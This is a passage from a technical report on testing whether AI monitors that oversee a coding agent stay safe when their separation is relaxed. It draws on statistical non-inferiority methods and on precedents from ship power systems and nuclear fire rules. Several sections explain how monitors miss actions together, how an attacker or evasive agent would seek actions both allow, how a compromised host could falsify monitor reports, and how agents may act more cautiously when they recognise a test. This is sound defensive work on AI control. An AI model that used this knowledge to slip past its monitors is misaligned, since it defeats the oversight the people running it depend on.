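The second row comes from a common statistical model in which suspicion scores follow bell curves. In this model, a correlation between the scores that produces a φ of 0.39 when each monitor misses 30% produces a φ of only 0.17 when each misses 1%. That happens to be close to the 0.19 of monitors A and B, but real monitors' scores may not follow bell curves, especially for unusual actions.

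Kohli's results are limited evidence that φ does not always fall with the error rate. φ was 0.44 in the task where the panel was wrong 7% of the time, higher than in the sentence task, where it was wrong 28% of the time. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and 7% is still much higher than 1%.

The effective number of votes is even less suitable for rare misses, because it measures how well averaging cancels out errors, whereas the safety of the pair depends on the few cases in which both monitors fail. Monitors A and B have twenty times as many joint misses as independent monitors would, yet their effective number of votes is 2 / (1 + 0.19), or about 1.7, which suggests that the developer has lost only a small part of the second monitor's benefit.

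The judges in these studies all read the same material, while monitors A and B receive partly different inputs, which may reduce their shared mistakes. But nobody chose the test items to deceive the judges. An attacker, or an agent trying to avoid detection, would look for actions that both monitors allow, so the joint miss rate could be much higher than in a test with ordinary mistakes.

### What this means for a shared base model

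Change 2 in the developer's proposal would put A and B on the same base model. The studies provide one argument for this change. If two different models already make many of the same mistakes, a second base model adds less protection than it appears to, so less protection is lost by giving it up.

But the claim for change 2 holds only if φ rises by no more than about 0.02. In Kohli's sentence task, φ was about 0.05 higher for pairs of models from the same developer than for pairs from different developers, and in the task of choosing between two answers it was 0.11 higher. The same-developer pairs were related models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Two monitors that run on the same model would probably be even more alike. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, a Llama model that can read images and the text model it was probably built on gave the same answer on 97% of the questions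 that both got wrong.

These gaps are not forecasts for a miss rate of 1%, but they do mean that an assessor should not accept the shared model on the assumption that φ will barely change. Giving A and B different instructions is also weak grounds for that assumption. When Kohli reworded the question for all nine judges, their errors stayed as closely correlated as before, although Kohli did not test two differently worded monitors on one model.

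Keeping two suppliers is not enough either, because some pairs of models share far more errors than others. Suppose a developer had chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first judge for Kohli's sentence task and wanted a second from another company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error rate of 32%, and Llama 4 Scout had one of 33%. But Kohli's correlations imply that Gemini and Claude were both wrong on about 234 of the 1,000 items, while Gemini and Llama were both wrong on only about 143. The developer could have found this difference only by running the candidates on the same items.

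## Testing for equivalence

Running both designs on the same harmful actions gives the developer two counts of joint misses, but similar counts don't by themselves show that the designs are equally safe. In an ordinary significance test, the developer assumes that the designs are equally safe and looks for evidence that they are not. The earlier result of three joint misses against two in 1,000 harmful actions is very weak evidence, so the developer would report "no significant difference". But these counts would also be unsurprising if the relaxed design let through 40 more harmful actions in 10,000.

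A smaller test is more likely to miss a real difference. With only 100 harmful actions, the developer would almost certainly find no significant difference even if the relaxed monitors always failed together. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, points out that a non-significant result is consistent with both equivalence and a test too small to detect anything. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less compute to run, performs as well as the original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance, and five had too little information to check the numbers.

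### Starting from the assumption that the relaxed design is worse

Drug companies face this problem when a good treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The company has to start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by the margin or more, and the data have to rule this out. For monitors, the assumption to disprove is:

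relaxed joint miss rate − baseline joint miss rate ≥ margin

The developer calculates the difference between the two rates and a 90% confidence interval around it, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. The claim passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. With a margin of five in 10,000, the results might be:

| Extra joint misses in 10,000 (best estimate) | Confidence interval | Does the claim pass? |
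|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | Yes |
| 0 | −9 to 9 | No, the test was too small |
| −2 | −10 to 6 | No, although the relaxed design did better |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | Yes, although the relaxed design is almost certainly a little worse |

A small test now makes it harder for the developer to show that the new design is acceptable. Statisticians call this approach a non-inferiority test and reserve "equivalence" for showing that a new design is neither much worse nor much better.

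The FDA normally allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Its guidance covers testing whether drugs work but not testing their safety. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does apply the method to safety, to rule out an unacceptable increase in the risk of a side effect.

### How many harmful actions the test needs

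If each design gets its own set of test cases, the number needed per design is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the joint miss rate, which the formula assumes is the same in both designs, and m is the margin. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of accepting a design that is worse by the full margin, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally safe. With p = 0.1% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs about 12,400 harmful actions per design, or about 15,700 if the 5% is lowered to the FDA's 2.5%. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough here because the monitors in each design would jointly miss only about 12 actions. The developer should therefore check the sample size by simulation and use an exact method for the final analysis.

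Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the test needs. A small real difference between the designs also increases that number. If the relaxed design actually misses 0.15%, only half of the margin is left, and the test needs about five times as many cases.

Sometimes the developer wants to show that joint misses are very rare and expects to see none in the test. If the true rate is p, the chance of no joint miss in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound after a test without a miss. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 cases if no miss occurs, or about 47,000 if one does. A design with a true rate of 0.005%, half the claimed limit, would get through 30,000 cases without a miss only 22% of the time, so a design has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably.

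### Running both designs on the same cases

The developer can reduce these numbers by giving both designs the same harmful actions. An action that both designs stop, or both let through, contributes nothing to the difference between them. What matters is d, the share of actions that exactly one design lets through:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

For two detectors tested on the same cases, *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range in which d can lie, from the difference between their error rates to the value expected if their errors were unrelated. If both designs jointly miss 0.1%, that is a range from 0 to about 0.2%:

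| Joint misses that the two designs have in common | d | Harmful actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.2% | 12,400 |
| Half | 0.1% | 6,200 |
| Four-fifths | 0.04% | 2,500 |

Even in the first row, the developer saves half the work of writing cases, because separate sets would take 24,800 in total. The figure in the last row is too optimistic because it relies on about one disagreement in the whole test. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 3,000 cases to rule out a loss of 0.1 percentage points, even if the designs never disagree. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, Singh found that pairing typically cut the number of cases to about a quarter.

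The disagreements are also worth reading one by one, because opposite changes can cancel out in the totals. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.6 percentage points in accuracy, yet each was right on about 9% of the questions where the other was wrong. A relaxed design could likewise have the same number of joint misses as the baseline, but the actions it lets through could be more serious.

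### Causing faults on purpose

Tests of judgement reveal little about faults that occur once every few years. For these, the developer can disable or corrupt each shared item and check that either at least one monitor still works or the agent stops. Ship operators test joined power systems in a similar way. The developer should run these tests in a copy of the company's systems, where harmful actions can't do real damage.

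| Item | Deliberate fault | Result the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Cut the power, fill the disk or let A use up the memory | The agent stops |
| Updates | Install a version that makes both monitors approve everything | The next hourly test action exposes it, and the agent stops |
| Threshold settings | Set A's threshold so high that A blocks nothing | B still blocks what it blocked before |
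| Administrator accounts | Try to change both monitors from one account | The system refuses or alerts a second person |
| A's verdict | Replace it with "allow" on harmful actions | B blocks as many as it does without a verdict |
| B's inventory | Remove a customer database from the list | A still blocks the deletion of that database |

The developer should repeat each fault at different moments and under different loads, because a monitor may recover from a crash between two actions but not from one during a verdict. If the agent stops in all of 300 trials, the 3/n rule puts its rate of failing to stop below 1%. An unnoticed fault in the shared host would let through an average of five harmful actions a year, so failing to stop 1% of the time would add only about 0.05 a year.

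Fault tests work for shared causes that someone can switch off, overload or alter. They can't expose a blind spot in a shared base model. Finding one requires testing the monitors on additional harmful actions. Fault tests also can't expose an error in the written policy or show how often a fault will occur.

A developer can test the response to a takeover of the shared host by having a colleague alter both monitors without warning and counting how many harmful test actions get through before anyone notices.

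### Test cases that are too easy or too familiar

If every test action is an obvious command to delete a database, both designs will block them all and look equally safe. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The EMA considers a trial with a third group on placebo scientifically ideal because it shows directly whether the trial can distinguish a good treatment from none. Ethical objections often rule out a placebo group in drug trials, but they don't apply to tests of monitors, so the developer can run A alone as a deliberately weak third design. A should miss about 100 harmful actions in 10,000, compared with 20 for the baseline pair. If A misses almost none, the test cases are too easy.

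The remedy is to add harder actions, but the developer must not choose those that the baseline missed in an earlier test. Some of those misses were bad luck, so selecting them makes the baseline look worse than it is. The developer can instead use models that belong to neither design to identify the hard actions.

Careless testing also makes designs look alike. The FDA warns that sloppiness, which tends to make an ordinary drug trial fail, can make a non-inferiority trial succeed when it should not. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A routing error that sent a tenth of the relaxed design's requests to the separated monitors would have a similar effect. The developer should log which host and model version answered each case to catch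 such an error. The developer should also check the grading, because in one small study by Singh, a different way of extracting answers from the same text raised a model's score from 23% to 57%.

Test cases that a base model saw in training cause a related problem. Monitors built on that model may recognise the harmful actions in a published set and still miss new ones. This can bias the comparison towards the relaxed design if the shared model has seen the set and the model it replaces has not. To detect this, the developer can check whether the monitors miss more cases that are reworded or were written after the model's training ended. New, secret cases reduce the problem, as long as the developer stops using them once a supplier could have seen them.

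### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that notices it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it does at work. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused more requests in runs where they said they might be being tested, but this is only a correlation. Other evidence suggests the effects are small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a gap in compliance of more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions, and a developer should measure both.

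A test of monitors can mislead if a cautious agent produces few harmful actions, or only clumsy ones that are easy to catch. The monitors are often language models as well and may be stricter with anything that looks like a test. The developer can ask another model to distinguish test sessions from real ones. If it can, the agent and the monitors probably can too.

Replaying real sessions with a harmful action inserted makes the test harder to recognise. It also tests both designs on the same actions, regardless of how the agent would have behaved. The developer can then add a few disarmed test actions to everyday work and see whether the monitors block them as often as in the main test.

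### Harmful actions are not random draws

The formulas treat test cases as independent random samples of the harmful actions that the monitors will meet. Developers often produce thousands of cases by varying a few scenarios, and these cases are far from independent. If each scenario has k variants and the correlation between their results is ρ (rho), then:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

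This has the same form as the formula for the effective number of votes on a panel of judges. With 124 scenarios, 100 variants of each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 12,400 cases give about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. Results that differ much more between scenarios than within them indicate this problem, and writing more scenarios with fewer variants of each reduces it.

Attackers present a harder problem because they look for whatever the monitors miss, and no confidence interval accounts for that search. At a joint miss rate of 0.2%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A shared base model makes misses easier to find, since the attacker can practise on one model instead of two.

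The developer can hire several teams to attack both designs with the same budget and compare how many attempts they need to get a harmful action past the monitors in each. Stopping the agent after a few blocked actions limits how many attempts a real attacker gets.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a change truly adds one joint miss in 10,000. If the margin is five in 10,000 and the developer planned the test for 80% power, the change has about a 63% chance of passing, so several such changes could pass in a row. Drug researchers call the resulting gradual loss biocreep.

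Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 drug and treatment trials to simulate how often such trials would accept a worse treatment. They assumed that 69% of new treatments are worse than the old one. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. This result depends on the 69% assumption, which may not hold for monitors. But a developer who relaxes separation to save money also has reason to expect that many proposed setups will be slightly worse than the current one.

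The remedy is again to compare each new design with the original separated one, much as *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends a consistent "gold-standard comparator" for drugs. This requires keeping the original design in working order, because its old results become outdated as agents and attacks change.

If a supplier withdraws one of the original base models, the developer can instead keep a running total of accepted losses and stop when the total reaches the original margin. The total should use the upper end of each confidence interval, since the best estimates may all be too low.

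### A test plan for the coding agent

Before testing, the developer gives the assessor the baseline, margins, grading rules and method of analysis, and agrees to report every attempt. Without this agreement to report, a developer could repeat the test until the design passed. A design that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing a single test but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

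The planned limits for changes 2 and 3 are very hard to test because each allows only two more joint misses in 10,000. Even if the baseline and relaxed designs share half of their joint misses, a paired test of the shared base model alone needs about 309,000 harmful actions. The EMA regards it as bad practice to choose a margin just because a test can achieve it, so the developer should not raise the total limit of five. But the developer can ask the assessor, before any testing, to merge the two limits into a single limit of four. The test then needs about 77,000 actions, but the assessor loses the separate guarantee for each change.

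Concentrating on hard actions reduces the number further. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of harmful actions are hard and account for nearly all joint misses. The developer can then allot three of the four extra joint misses to hard actions and one to easy ones. Both limits must hold, so each needs 97.5% confidence to give at least 95% overall. That takes about 8,700 hard actions, plus 37,000 easy ones on which the relaxed design has no joint misses.

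This saving depends on knowing how common hard actions are in real use. If their share is 10%, the same test result means twice the loss.

| Step | What the developer does | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Runs A alone, the baseline pair and the relaxed pair on 500 hard actions | A alone misses about 100 and the baseline about 20; the relaxed pair is close to the baseline |
| Fault tests | Causes each fault 300 times | The agent stops or the other monitor works every time |
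| Main comparison | Runs both pairs on 8,700 hard and 37,000 easy actions, with the rule engine off | Upper limit below three extra joint misses in 10,000 from hard actions; no joint misses by the relaxed pair on easy ones |
| Misleading text | Has B judge 1,500 actions that deceived A, with and without A's verdict | Upper limit below two extra misses by B in 100 |
| Attack | Gives several teams the same budget against each design | No clear drop in the attempts needed |
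| Complete design | Repeats the main comparison with the rule engine on, then runs the relaxed design beside the baseline on real work | No new kind of joint miss |

The pilot is meant to stop a bad proposal early. If sharing a base model doubled joint misses, the relaxed pair would miss about 40 of the 500 hard actions instead of 20, and the developer could skip the main comparison. The figure of 1,500 for misleading text assumes that seeing A's verdict changes B's decision on about a tenth of the actions.

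If the shared base model is the one that A already uses, A is the same in both designs, so any action that A blocks is safe in both. The main comparison therefore requires B to judge only the actions that A allows, about 1,700 of the hard ones and very few of the easy ones. The developer should store A's verdicts and reuse them, since a language model may give a different verdict on a second run.

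If the upper limit for hard actions is four instead of three, the claim has not passed, even if the best estimate is zero. Adding cases until the limit falls far enough would raise the chance of accepting a worse design. The developer can plan a larger second round, but must set its size and a stricter error rate for each round before the first round begins.

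## Ships that join their redundant power systems

Drilling rigs, shuttle tankers and ships that support underwater robots often have to stay in one place without an anchor. They use dynamic positioning, in which a computer tracks the vessel's position and adjusts its thrusters (propellers that push it in whatever direction is needed) to hold it there. The thrusters usually run on electricity from diesel generators, so a blackout sets the vessel adrift. A rig that drifts while connected to a well may have to make an emergency disconnection, and doing so too late could damage the well and spill oil.

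These vessels therefore carry redundant generators, which designers divide into separate groups. Keeping the groups separate burns more fuel, so shipowners want to join them, and they claim that the joined system is just as safe.

### What a single fault may do

The main international standard is IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017), also known as MSC.1/Circ.1580. IMO, the International Maritime Organization, is the United Nations agency for shipping. Its guidelines divide vessels into three equipment classes according to the faults they can survive:

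| Class | Faults after which the vessel must still hold its position |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Any single fault in an active component, such as a generator, thruster or switchboard |
| 3 | As in class 2, plus the failure of any pipe or cable, and a fire or flood that destroys everything in one compartment |

In classes 2 and 3, one mistaken action by the crew also counts as a single fault if it is reasonably probable. The operating company and its customer choose the class for each job based on what would happen if the vessel lost position. The crew must operate the vessel so that it would stay within its limits if the worst single fault happened at any moment.

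### Open and closed bus-ties

Each group of generators feeds its own section of the switchboard, and each section supplies some of the thrusters. A bus-tie breaker is a large switch that connects two sections. When it is open, each section is a separate power system, and an electrical fault in one normally leaves the other running. When it is closed, all the generators share the whole load.

Suppose each of two sections needs 40% of one generator's output, and the operator wants both to keep power if a generator stops. With the breaker open, each section needs two running generators, so four run at 20% load each. With the breaker closed, two generators at 40% load are enough, because either can carry the whole load at 80%. DNV's *Promoting more robust DP power systems with closed bus-ties* puts the savings in maintenance alone at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, depending on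 the vessel. DNV is a classification society, an organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships follow them. DNV's *Closing the door on unnecessary risk* (2015) also warns that in areas with strict emissions limits, a vessel with open breakers might use up its permitted emissions before it finishes the job.

A closed breaker lets a fault spread from one power system to another. If one generator receives too much fuel, it takes load from the others and disturbs the frequency of the whole system. According to the Marine Technology Society's *Power Plant Common Cause Failures* (2012), blackouts typically happen because such a fault pushes healthy generators outside their limits and their own protection shuts them down. A short circuit anywhere in a joined system also makes the voltage dip everywhere, which can switch off healthy thrusters.

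### The meaning of "equivalent integrity"

In class 2, IMO allows closed breakers if they open automatically when a fault could spread. In class 3, IMO says they should be open during operation unless "equivalent integrity of power operation can be accepted according to paragraph 3.1.4" (paragraph 3.2.4).

IMO gives no margin and does not separately define equivalent integrity. Paragraph 3.1.4, which mainly concerns control computers, accepts a connection between redundant systems if the crew operates it so that a failure cannot spread through it. Paragraph 3.1.5 adds that such connections should be few and should fail to the safest condition. Both paragraphs repeat that a failure in one system should "in no case be transferred" to the other.

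This standard therefore allows no fault to spread between sections, even if joining them reduces the total number of failures by preventing generator breakdowns. Taken literally, it would rule out every closed breaker, because the voltage dip from a short circuit always reaches both sections. In practice, classification societies ask whether the healthy section keeps working through the dip.

IMO also asks any government that approves an alternative design to attach a summary of the technical information to the vessel's acceptance document, so later inspectors can see what the approval relied on.

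### The evidence that classification societies require

For years the industry could not agree on what evidence was enough. In 2015, DNV GL (now DNV) issued design guidance that required live short-circuit tests, in which engineers deliberately short-circuit the real vessel's power system. DNV's current recommended practice, RP-0591, has three labels for vessels with closed breakers (CB, CBS and CBT), which carry added technical and testing requirements. The guide from the American classification society ABS (2024) incorporates IMO's guidelines and industry guidance on surviving electrical faults.

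The Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Dynamic Positioning Systems with Closed Bus-Ties* (2025) has a similar set of labels and shows in detail what evidence stands behind each:

| Evidence | No closed-breaker label | CLB | CLB-S | CLB-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of possible failures and their effects | Basic | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| Automatic separation after a fault | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
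| Computer simulation of the power system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated faults using test equipment built into the vessel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Live short-circuit and earth-fault tests | No | No | No | Yes |

For class 3, the Indian Register's default is open breakers. It accepts closed breakers only when analysis, simulation and testing verify that the system has equivalent integrity.

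Some of its requirements are for fault resistance, meant to make faults rare. Switchboards, for example, need insulated conductors, arc detectors or other protection against electrical arcs. Other requirements are for fault tolerance, the ability to keep working after a fault. Protective devices must detect a fault quickly and disconnect the faulty part without cutting off healthy ones. If the first device does not act, an independent back-up must isolate the fault in another way. Equipment in the healthy sections must ride through the disturbance, staying connected and running without a restart or help from the crew.

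A protective device may fail unnoticed long before anyone needs it. IMO calls for monitoring wherever such a hidden failure would remove redundancy, and the Indian Register suggests self-tests, comparisons between signals, and regular signals that show a device is still running. The Register does not accept that these checks eliminate hidden failures, so Class 3 vessels with closed breakers need two independent barriers for every protective function, even if the first barrier monitors itself.

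Joined systems can also pass bad information to each other. The Indian Register wants separate communication lines for the redundant groups where possible. Generators must also be able to share load without communicating. In this "droop" mode, each generator's frequency falls slightly as its load rises, which is enough to balance the load between them. If a vessel uses communication lines to balance load and they fail, the generators must switch to droop mode automatically.

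Engineers first model the whole electrical network and simulate different faults in different places to find the worst one. They may then choose a more practical and less risky fault for the live test. If the measurements match the model's predictions, they have better grounds to trust the model about faults too dangerous to cause on purpose. DNV's 2015 article also argues for combining simulation with live tests, because nobody can test every power level and configuration.

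How much live testing this takes is still disputed. DNV GL argued in 2015 that only testing gave sufficiently reliable data, but added that it might adjust its requirements as calculation methods improved. The Indian Register's basic CLB label already requires no live short circuit. OneStep Power claims that its own product, a test method called the "Equivalent Integrity Protocol", provides at least as much evidence as a live short circuit. But MTS reports that live tests have revealed design flaws and installation errors that engineers could not easily have found otherwise, so anyone who wants to replace live tests should show that the alternative finds the same problems.

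The last safeguard is recovery from a blackout. DNV and the Indian Register both require automatic recovery, with the positioning computer receiving "ready" signals from the thrusters within 45 seconds. DNV's *Clarifications on blackout recovery requirements for DP notation closed bus-ties qualifiers* proposes an exception for propellers driven directly by large two-stroke engines, as on some shuttle tankers. These would have to recover "as soon as possible", a much weaker requirement than 45 seconds, and the crew could help start them. Operators would still have to measure the actual recovery times and put them in the vessel's manuals. The proposal would also exempt up to one bow thruster and one stern thruster in certain switchboard layouts. DNV aims to finish the revision in October 2026.

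Recovering power only shortens the time a vessel is adrift. It is not evidence of equivalent integrity, because a vessel that needs to recover after a fault has spread has already failed IMO's test.

For approval, the Indian Register also requires new tests at least every five years and after any major change that could affect how the system rides through faults.

### Open breakers as a baseline

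Steven Cargill, a dynamic positioning specialist at DNV, argues that closing the breakers is not "replacing a perfect system with an imperfect one", because vessels with open breakers have partial blackouts more often and sometimes lose all power too. According to MTS, the partial blackouts happen because a separate section has fewer generators to absorb the loss of one, so a fault that a joined system would survive can black out the section.

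Many shared causes of failure can also affect redundant systems when the breaker between them is open. MTS lists contaminated fuel, blocked cooling water and errors in identical software, among others. Opening or closing the breaker can also be risky. The U.S. Coast Guard investigated a vessel that lost position after its breaker was opened for maintenance that was two years overdue. A generator protection circuit malfunctioned, and a design flaw elsewhere in the power system made the consequences worse.

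Cargill concludes that closed systems with modern protection can be more robust in everyday use. This may well be true, but everyday robustness is not what IMO's test measures. Take two invented records, each covering 20 years:

| Blackouts in 20 years | Breakers open | Breakers closed |
|---|---|---|
| One section only | 10 | 2 |
| Whole vessel | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

The vessel with closed breakers has far fewer blackouts. But it has twice as many blackouts of the whole vessel, which matter most because a class 3 vessel should hold its position after losing one section. DNV's article gives no figures to show which arrangement does better in practice, and it acknowledges that few class 3 vessels have closed breakers so far. *Dynamic Positioning Power Plant System Reliability and Design*, by Garg, Weingarth and Shah, describes a similar trade-off, in which closed breakers make the power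 plant more tolerant of faults but do not guarantee that the vessel keeps its thrust.

DNV GL itself raised a serious objection to the joined system in 2015, which is that it is much more complex and tightly integrated, and so harder to build, verify and operate safely. An open breaker blocks many electrical faults whether or not anyone has thought of them. Once it is closed, MTS says, designers must deal adequately with every failure mode that the separation used to contain. The vessel's safety then depends on how completely they have identified those failure modes.

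Some of the organisations that judge these designs also have a commercial interest in them. DNV's *Dynamic Positioning Systems* (2011) lists both classification and consultancy among the company's services. In DNV's 2015 article, Cargill, who works in its advisory business, promotes that business's mathematical modelling for closed-breaker vessels, while another part of DNV approves such vessels. This does not show that any approval was wrong, and the people who understand these systems best may be hard to find elsewhere. But even without a commercial interest, an organisation that both builds and judges a model may overlook the same fault twice. An assessor of AI monitors should therefore not have helped design them, or should at least have someone else check the list of possible faults.

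### Blackouts on vessels with closed breakers

*Closed bus* (International Marine Contractors Association, 2023) describes a blackout on an offshore construction vessel that its classification society had tested and certified to operate with closed breakers. The vessel had three redundant sections. The crew regularly practised recovery from a full blackout, and all six thrusters were usually back within 25 to 30 seconds.

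The fault began in the circuit breaker that connected one generator to the switchboard. One of its three poles conducted electricity even when the breaker was open. The protection system detected an abnormal voltage and stopped the generator from reconnecting, but left it running. Two of the generator's voltage transformers, which supply measurements to the control equipment, then overheated or broke down one after the other. The second failure sent voltage surges through the faulty pole into all three sections, damaging voltage-sensing circuits in every switchboard. All the generators and thrusters shut down, and the same damage disabled automatic recovery and manual control. The vessel drifted until the crew reset the breakers on the measuring circuits.

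IMCA concludes that the design contained failure modes nobody had identified. The recovery drills had been realistic for an ordinary blackout, but this fault also disabled the equipment needed for recovery. IMCA advises crews to open the bus-ties whenever they are unsure about a fault.

Faults can spread through control systems as well as through short circuits and voltage surges. In another case, described in IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01-24* (2024), a single input/output module for one generator failed in the power management system, the computer system that matches supply to demand. This limited the thrust of every thruster, and the vessel lost position and had to disconnect in an emergency. In its guidelines, the Indian Register now tells designers to treat an unintended reduction in thruster power as a possible common-cause failure.

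Operators can also make a fault worse. IMCA's *Case Study* on a closed-breaker blackout describes an operator who faced too many alarms, saw one engine at full load and mistakenly disconnected it. A healthy generator may be at full load because it is making up for a faulty one. Opening the bus-tie would have confined the problem to one section without anyone needing to identify the faulty generator.

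IMCA's *Closed bus common cause* (2022) describes a pipeline survey ship whose crew closed the breakers between its power systems because drifting in open water would do little harm. They also connected all the engines to one fuel tank so that they could clean the other. The fuel contained water and sludge, and on the third day the filters clogged and every engine stopped, including the standby engines that had just started. Open breakers alone would probably not have prevented this, because all the engines drew on the same fuel. The ship's operating guidelines allowed closed breakers for low-risk work, but it was unclear whether anyone had considered the fuel system as well.

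These cases show how faults spread but not how often, because IMCA collects anonymous reports that don't record how many hours vessels spend with breakers open or closed. Investigations can also omit essential facts. In its comments on *DP2 semi-submersible MODU DP incident*, IMCA notes that the investigators had not considered the bus-tie's position, although the event showed how a failure in one group could affect the other through the bus-tie.

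### What carries over to AI monitors

The shared host in change 1 is the closest counterpart to a closed bus-tie. It saves money by joining two systems, and the faults that can spread through it are mostly ones that engineers can list and cause on purpose, as in the fault tests for monitors. A host crash is also much easier to handle than a short circuit at sea, because a coding agent can usually just stop. A vessel needs power to stay where it is, so its healthy section has to keep working through a fault.

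The 2023 blackout shows why the mechanism that stops the agent must not depend on the shared host. If that host both runs the monitors and reports whether they work, an intruder who controls it can falsify the reports. Another machine should send the hourly test actions and be able to stop the agent.

The developer could also match separation to the task, as ships do. MTS describes a joined configuration for less critical tasks and a more protected one for critical activity. The coding agent might use the relaxed design in a test environment and the separated one whenever it can reach customer data. As the pipeline survey shows, the developer would then have to specify everything that may change in the relaxed mode, or people may relax several protections at once because the work seems harmless.

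Load sharing on ships is a useful precedent for change 3. Generators may exchange signals, but they must be able to work without those signals. Similarly, B should be able to judge an action without A's verdict, and should do so automatically if the verdict is missing or A has failed a test action. This fallback helps only with detectable faults.

The shared base model in change 2 has no good counterpart on a ship. Engineers know the main kinds of electrical fault, can calculate their effects from well-understood physics, and can check the calculations by causing a real fault. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model might misread a command, or a simulation that reliably predicts how it will classify an unfamiliar action. A short circuit also changes the voltage, which lets a breaker respond in a fraction of a second, whereas two monitors that both mistake a harmful action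 for a harmless one produce no signal that could trigger a response.

A developer could keep a second base model ready and switch B to it when something looks wrong, but would first have to notice the problem. The developer also cannot promise, as IMO's standard requires, that no failure will affect both monitors. The case for sharing a base model still depends on the measured joint miss rate, and models are likely to change far more often than every five years.

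## Fire separation in nuclear power plants

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam sealing the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables, including cables for redundant safety systems that ran close together. One reactor lost its emergency core cooling, and operators kept the core covered with water with pumps designed for other jobs.

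Five years later, the NRC issued Appendix R, a set of fire protection rules for plants licensed before 1979. After a fire, a plant must still be able to stop the reactor and remove the heat that the fuel goes on producing. Section III.G.2 of Appendix R applies when two redundant systems for this job have cables or equipment in the same fire area. Outside the reactor's containment building, the plant must protect one of them in one of three ways:

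- a barrier that withstands fire for three hours
- more than 20 feet (about six metres) of horizontal space with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression, such as sprinklers
- a one-hour barrier around one system, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression.

The rule already lets plants use a barrier with a fire rating two hours shorter if the area has detectors and sprinklers to deal with the fire sooner. But all three options keep one system undamaged without anyone having to act. Some plant owners wanted to let the fire damage both systems and send an operator to work the valves and switches by hand. Developers who offer human review in place of separation between AI monitors are proposing a similar substitution.

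### Meeting the purpose of a rule

Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.12, the NRC can exempt a plant from a rule if the law allows it, special circumstances exist, and the exemption creates no undue risk to public health or safety and is consistent with the common defence and security. In the cases below, the owners argued that applying the rule was not needed to achieve its underlying purpose, which is a narrower claim than equivalence.

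The result depends heavily on how broadly the regulator defines the rule's purpose. The NRC's *Request for Exemption Regarding the Use of Operator Manual Actions* (2017), a decision about the Millstone plant in Connecticut, gives a narrow purpose for section III.G.2 and a broad one for section III.G as a whole. The narrow purpose is to keep one of the redundant systems free of fire damage, which an operator cannot achieve by opening a valve by hand after the fire has destroyed its controls. The NRC applied the broad purpose of preserving the ability to shut down safely, which the operator may well achieve.

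A developer could do the same. Having a person restore deleted files afterwards might serve the purpose of preventing lasting damage, but it does not serve the purpose of having at least one working monitor for every action. The assessor should settle which purpose the separation is meant to serve before evaluating the substitute.

### The Indian Point requests

From 2000, NRC inspectors found that some plants were relying on operators' actions where the rule required physical protection. The NRC told the industry in 2006 that each of these actions needed NRC approval, and later gave plants until 6 March 2009 to correct the problem or apply for an exemption. Entergy, which ran the Indian Point plant north of New York City, applied for exemptions on the last day. According to the NRC's *NRC Completes Review of Fire Protection Exemption Requests at Indian Point*, in February 2012 the agency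 refused the requests for 24 of 30 fire zones at Unit 2 and 18 of 20 at Unit 3.

The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2; Exemption* (2012) gives the evidence for each zone. Five of them show what mattered:

| Zone at Unit 2 | Fuel load | Fire detectors | Automatic suppression | Minutes needed / available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine oil reservoir | High | Yes | Foam at the reservoir | 10 / 60 | Granted |
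| Air compressors | Low | No | No | 10 / 60 | Refused |
| Coolant pumps 21 and 22 | Low | Above the pumps | No | 28 / 75 | Granted |
| Outer ring of the containment building | Low | No | No | 28 / 75 | Refused |
| Corridor in the auxiliary building | Moderate | Yes | No | 74 / 75 for one action, 78 / 75 for another | Refused |

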